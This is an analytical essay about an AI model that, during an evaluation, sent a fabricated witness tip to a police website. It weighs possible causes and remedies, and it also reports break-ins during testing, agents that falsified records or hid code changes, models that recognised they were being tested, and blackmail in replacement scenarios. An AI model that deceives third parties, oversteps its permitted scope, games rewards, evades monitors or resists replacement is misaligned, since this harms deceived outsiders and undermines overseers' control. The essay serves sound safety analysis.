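Even on the factory view, the missing rule explains only how a message could get out, not why it described a false memory. Omitting the rule could still make Anthropic responsible for the tip, as leaving the pool can make a lifeguard responsible for a drowning, even if the omission didn't produce the tip's contents.

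Anthropic made a similar distinction in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which calls the models' actions in the summer's break-ins misaligned even though the open internet connection was an accident. The assessment also describes an automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, which picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access for closer review. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. Some of the 9.2 million runs may not have been online, since a web address in a transcript doesn't prove a live connection, but the result suggests that internet access alone isn't enough to produce a break-in.

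The British exercise allows a more direct comparison. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had not told the models to avoid the internet, a gap much like the one in Philadelphia. Mythos 5 committed all nine violations in its 43 runs, while five other models stayed in bounds across 44 runs. If the runs were otherwise alike and the choice of model made no difference, all nine violations would fall to Mythos 5 by chance only about once in 900 times. The faulty prompt in some runs complicates the comparison, but all the models had the open connection, so it cannot explain the difference between them. Anthropic does not appear to have published a similar comparison of several models working on the police page under the same five rules.

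## What each explanation would have Anthropic change

The missing rule allowed the message to be sent, and something in the model produced the false sighting, so fixing one problem might not fix the other. Each explanation has its own remedy, and nobody outside Anthropic knows which explanation is right. It therefore matters whether a remedy would have kept the tip from the police even if the explanation behind it were wrong.

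| Explanation | Remedy | Would it have stopped the tip if another explanation were true? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Repair training tasks that reward workarounds | Probably not |
| Hallucination | Train the model to admit ignorance and let it decline | Perhaps, if it also learned to leave forms empty |
| Mistaking the site for a test | Train the model to treat a doubtful setting as real | Perhaps, but not if it thought the site was real and sending was allowed |
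| Unclear instructions | Add a rule against sending forms | Probably |
| Unclear instructions | Use offline copies of websites | Yes |

### Repairing the rewards

Anthropic began its big overhaul of training environments in April 2026, three months before the tip, but it had released Haiku 4.5 the previous autumn. Better environments improve the models Anthropic trains next. To change Haiku 4.5, the company would have to train it further or replace it.

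After the summer's break-ins, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and added a classifier that looks for escape attempts during training. It adjusted the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Such a reward could teach the model to replace crude workarounds with subtle ones.

Such repairs would have helped if a loophole in the scoring had taught Haiku 4.5 to finish tasks by any means, but not if it had learned to invent entries on practice forms. The simplest repair in that case is to supply a made-up name, address and story with each form, so that the model copies the details and never has to invent them.

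Anthropic could also add practice forms that the model should leave alone. Among the forms for which the model has no facts, let q be the share where the right answer is to stop. Stopping scores 1 on those forms and 0 on the rest. Inventing an entry loses k points on those forms and earns 1 on the rest. If the model can't tell which kind of form it has, inventing averages (1 − q) − qk and stopping averages q, so stopping pays better only when

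q > 1/(2 + k).

More than a third of these forms would have to be ones the model should leave alone if the penalty were 1, and more than a sixth if it were 4. A few such forms among thousands of ordinary practice forms would therefore have little effect, unless the model learned to recognise from the page when a real person might rely on its answer.

### Permission to leave the form empty

Haiku 4.5 already declined most of the quiz questions it couldn't answer, so more training on such questions would have helped little. It would have needed to learn that leaving a form empty is also acceptable.

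The designers could have added one line to the prompt letting the model report that a page offered no suitable task. This might have worked under several of the explanations, but similar permission had only a weak effect on Haiku 4.5 in its coding tests.

It is harder to decide what honesty training should penalize. Developers want a model to be able to write a witness statement for a crime novel or a police training manual, and a penalty on every false first-person sentence would discourage that. It would be better to train the model not to send a false statement to someone who will take it as true. A model that had learned this would probably have withheld the tip if the sighting was sample text, a lie or a stock phrase. The training would not have helped if the model took the sighting for a real memory or assumed that nobody would read the form.

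### Treating a doubtful site as real

This remedy requires training that changes what a model does when it is unsure whether it is being tested, so that it picks another task if there is even a small chance of a real detective. Anthropic found with Mythos 5 that giving a model better evidence about its surroundings isn't enough. Tests would also be more informative if a model behaved the same way in tests and in real use, because recognising a test would no longer change the result.

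This change would make training harder. To practice on a mock shop, the model has to enter a false name and card number, which it should refuse to do on a site it treats as real. Developers would have to tell it which sites are mock-ups, and wrongly telling it that a real site is a mock-up would be dangerous, as it was in the summer's break-ins.

As a partial answer, Anthropic's August guidance asks outside testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the test ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies after the model finds out that a claim about the test is false. On the police page, "do not send any form" would have been safer than "these forms go nowhere", even if the designers believed that the forms went nowhere.

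Training of this kind might also help a model that never considered whether the site was real, as long as the training taught it to do so. It would not help a model that recognised the police site and concluded that its instructions allowed it to send the form.

### Rules and offline copies

A rule against sending forms would have had a good chance of stopping the tip under any of the explanations, since Haiku 4.5 seems to have followed the other specific rules. An offline copy of the page would certainly have stopped it, because none of the buttons would have sent anything to the police.

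Copies take work because someone has to save the pages and imitate what each site does when a visitor clicks something. A browser that loads live pages but doesn't transmit what the agent types would take less work, and it would have preserved the variety of random pages. But it would need exceptions for search boxes and similar features, and each exception could let through text that should have been blocked.

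Offline copies of websites might also worsen the confusion between tests and reality. A model trained almost entirely on copies has good reason to take the next website for a copy too, so the safest way to practise could leave it less careful on the real web. The risk comes mainly from training, since a model doesn't normally learn from its evaluations. Developers could offset it by adding practice in which the model has to assume that somebody is reading.

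### What Anthropic did

Anthropic shut down the process that sent the tip, and on October 9 it announced that it had cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that the company had also moved some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and was moving its internal agents to "centrally managed infrastructure with strong containment". Central management helps because a team that runs its own script also has to choose the safeguards, and may forget one. In August the company was already building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

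Those August measures did not stop the process, which apparently kept running for four weeks after Anthropic described them. This was probably because the measures focused on cybersecurity tests, unreleased models and internal use of Anthropic's most capable models, while Haiku 4.5 was a small, released model visiting ordinary web pages. The August classifier for evaluations looked for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. Haiku 4.5 had been given internet access deliberately and did not escape its environment. Anthropic conceded at the time that its earlier monitoring work had not covered evaluations, where it generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

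By October, Anthropic had built new automated checks, and it reported that they blocked all the described cases in testing. It has said little about how they work, but they probably work broadly like the August classifier, which stops a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

Blocking known cases is an easy test to pass, because the developers knew those cases when they built the checks. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, an article on a marketing news site, points out that Anthropic investigated itself and gave no number for the incidents it found or the transcripts it reviewed. The number of cases matters because a check that catches all of n randomly drawn cases could still have a true miss rate as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That is 15 percent for 20 cases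 and 3 percent for 100. The known cases were not drawn at random from future ones, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a false-alarm rate either. That rate matters because a check that blocked every online form would also have blocked the tip, but it would make the agent unusable.

Forms are also harder to screen than break-ins. The tip reads like a real one, so a check can recognise it as false only by considering that a program wrote it during an exercise. Anthropic's August guidance recommends a monitor that is given the scope of the exercise and flags anything outside it. The instructions in Philadelphia did not put forms out of scope, which left the model free to send the tip and could have led such a monitor to pass it. The October checks presumably don't depend on the prompt in this way, since they blocked the tip when applied retrospectively.

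Anthropic was to keep live access off until it had confirmed that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". It gave no public threshold for "reliably". As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced such a confirmation or restored access. Its October 23 assessment of the British case mentions a related change at the UK AI Security Institute, which no longer enables internet access by default in its hacking tests.

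The cutoff also applies only to evaluations. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, the Korean summary of the report, lists Anthropic's everyday internal use among the places where Claude sent forms it shouldn't have and got around tokens or fees. In October, Anthropic was still scanning records of that internal use, along with lower-risk transcripts and the reinforcement learning environments in which Claude has internet access, and promised to report any new cases.

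### What stays the same outside the test

Most of these measures would have kept the tip from reaching the police, regardless of why the model invented it, but most would also leave the model as likely to invent a witness as before.

| Measure | Would it have stopped the tip whatever the cause? | Does it change the model itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the process | Yes | No |
| Cutting live internet access | Yes | No |
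| Offline copies of websites | Yes | No |
| Central infrastructure | Only if its defaults blocked forms | No |
| Automated checks | Yes, if they recognised the tip | No, though they can also protect customers |
| A rule against sending forms | Probably | No |
| Further training | It depends on the cause | Yes, if the lesson carries over |

The measures in the first three rows work whatever the cause, because they remove the recipient. They can't remove it for a customer who connects Claude to a browser to send forms. Anthropic wrote in August that containment and monitoring "don't address why the model took such actions in the first place". Cross likewise argued that cutting internet access gains time but doesn't produce agents that stop at a boundary.

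Automated checks are the only measure outside training that could also be used when customers run the model. Customers need most of the forms their agents send, so a check has to pick out the rare harmful one. If one form in 10,000 is harmful and the check wrongly blocks 1 percent of the good ones, it will stop about 100 good forms for each bad one it catches. A company might accept that in its own tests, but customers would probably complain or turn the check off.

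### Whether training can fix the disposition

Anthropic acknowledged in October that its alignment training is not enough on its own for search and computer use, at least in the short term. Haiku 4.5 is a good example of the problem because, according to one well-known measure, Anthropic had already fixed its behaviour.

The measure is the company's blackmail evaluation, in which a model working for a fictional firm learns that it faces replacement and finds compromising information about an executive. In tests before its 2025 release, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96 percent of the scenarios, according to The Jerusalem Post. Every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 on has had a perfect score, so Haiku 4.5 had passed the test well before it invented a witness for the Philadelphia police.

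That shows that a perfect score on one kind of misconduct is little evidence that a model will avoid a milder kind in a more ordinary setting. It doesn't show that the training failed at its purpose, because the blackmail scenarios threatened the model or set its goals against each other, and the police page did neither. The score may also overstate how well Haiku 4.5 behaves, since the model often remarked that it was in a test when it met scenarios of this sort.

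The research behind the improvement suggests what kind of training might have helped. Anthropic believes the blackmail came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) compared ways of training older Claude models not to blackmail. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits of the model's behaviour. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, a task quite unlike the test, cut its own misbehaviour in the test's fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

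If this holds for web forms, training the model on a few thousand examples of leaving police tip forms alone would be the wrong fix. The model might learn to avoid police websites but still send an invented complaint to a child protection hotline. Training it on why people need to be able to rely on what strangers tell them would be more likely to prevent both.

Ethics is obviously involved when a model is asked for advice on a dilemma or put through the blackmail test. But Haiku 4.5 had only a page with a form on it and an instruction to produce an example task. If it never considered who would read the message, even good principles about deceiving people may not have affected what it did. The training would have to teach the model to notice such situations as well as handle them, and success on openly ethical dilemmas is only indirect evidence that it would.

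In one experiment, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and brought the model's alignment scores close to those of Anthropic's production models. So training can improve the scores a great deal with fairly few resources. But the target was the production models' scores, and Anthropic says those models' training is insufficient for search and computer use.

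A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes what the company found after the progress on blackmail. Its case studies include agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. These cases resemble the tip more than blackmail does, since most involve misleading someone during routine work.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, described a more general problem. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which found that some kinds of training carry over and others don't. But given Lindsey's claim, it would be unwise to assume that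 a fix that works in the cases Anthropic tested also works in others.

Anthropic could test this for forms by training two copies of a model, one on principles and the other on examples of forms to leave alone. The examples would come only from shops and job applications. Anthropic could then try both models on offline copies of crime tip lines and complaint pages that were not in either model's training data. The test should also include forms that a user has a good reason to send, because otherwise a model that refuses every form would get a perfect score.

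### Responses from outside

The Philadelphia police said developers must "take all appropriate steps necessary" to restrict their models, according to TechRadar's *Philadelphia police say AI companies must 'take all appropriate steps necessary'*. That wording leaves open which steps, and the most thorough one, cutting off internet access, has drawbacks. In response to the disclosures, the AI researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out how useful that access is. Without it, Anthropic would lose comparable scores on public search tests. A long cutoff would also leave the company knowing less about how its models behave on real websites, where customers would still be using them.

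Conrad Stosz of Transluce called for independent verification, though he also found it "encouraging" that Anthropic had disclosed the incidents voluntarily. Outside verification could have stopped the tip only if somebody had reviewed the exercise beforehand. It would be most useful for the October checks, since an outsider could try them on cases that Anthropic's developers had never seen and publish both the misses and the false alarms. There is some precedent for this, since Anthropic said in August that it planned to work with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on an independent review of the summer's cybersecurity incidents.

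The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump created on October 4, responded to the incidents by demanding that AI companies immediately report unauthorised agent behaviour, provide remediation to those affected and cooperate with law enforcement. It said this was "not optional". Cross calls the demand the administration's most direct intervention on the behaviour of AI agents so far, but mentions no penalty for companies that ignore it.

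In the Philadelphia case, a duty to report immediately could have shortened only the last nine days of the delay, because a company can't report a false message before finding it. Such a duty could also discourage searching, because a company that reviews its old transcripts will have more to report than one that doesn't. A requirement to review agents' messages to outside websites within, say, a few days of sending would avoid that problem, and it would apply whether a false message was caused by the model's training or by its instructions.
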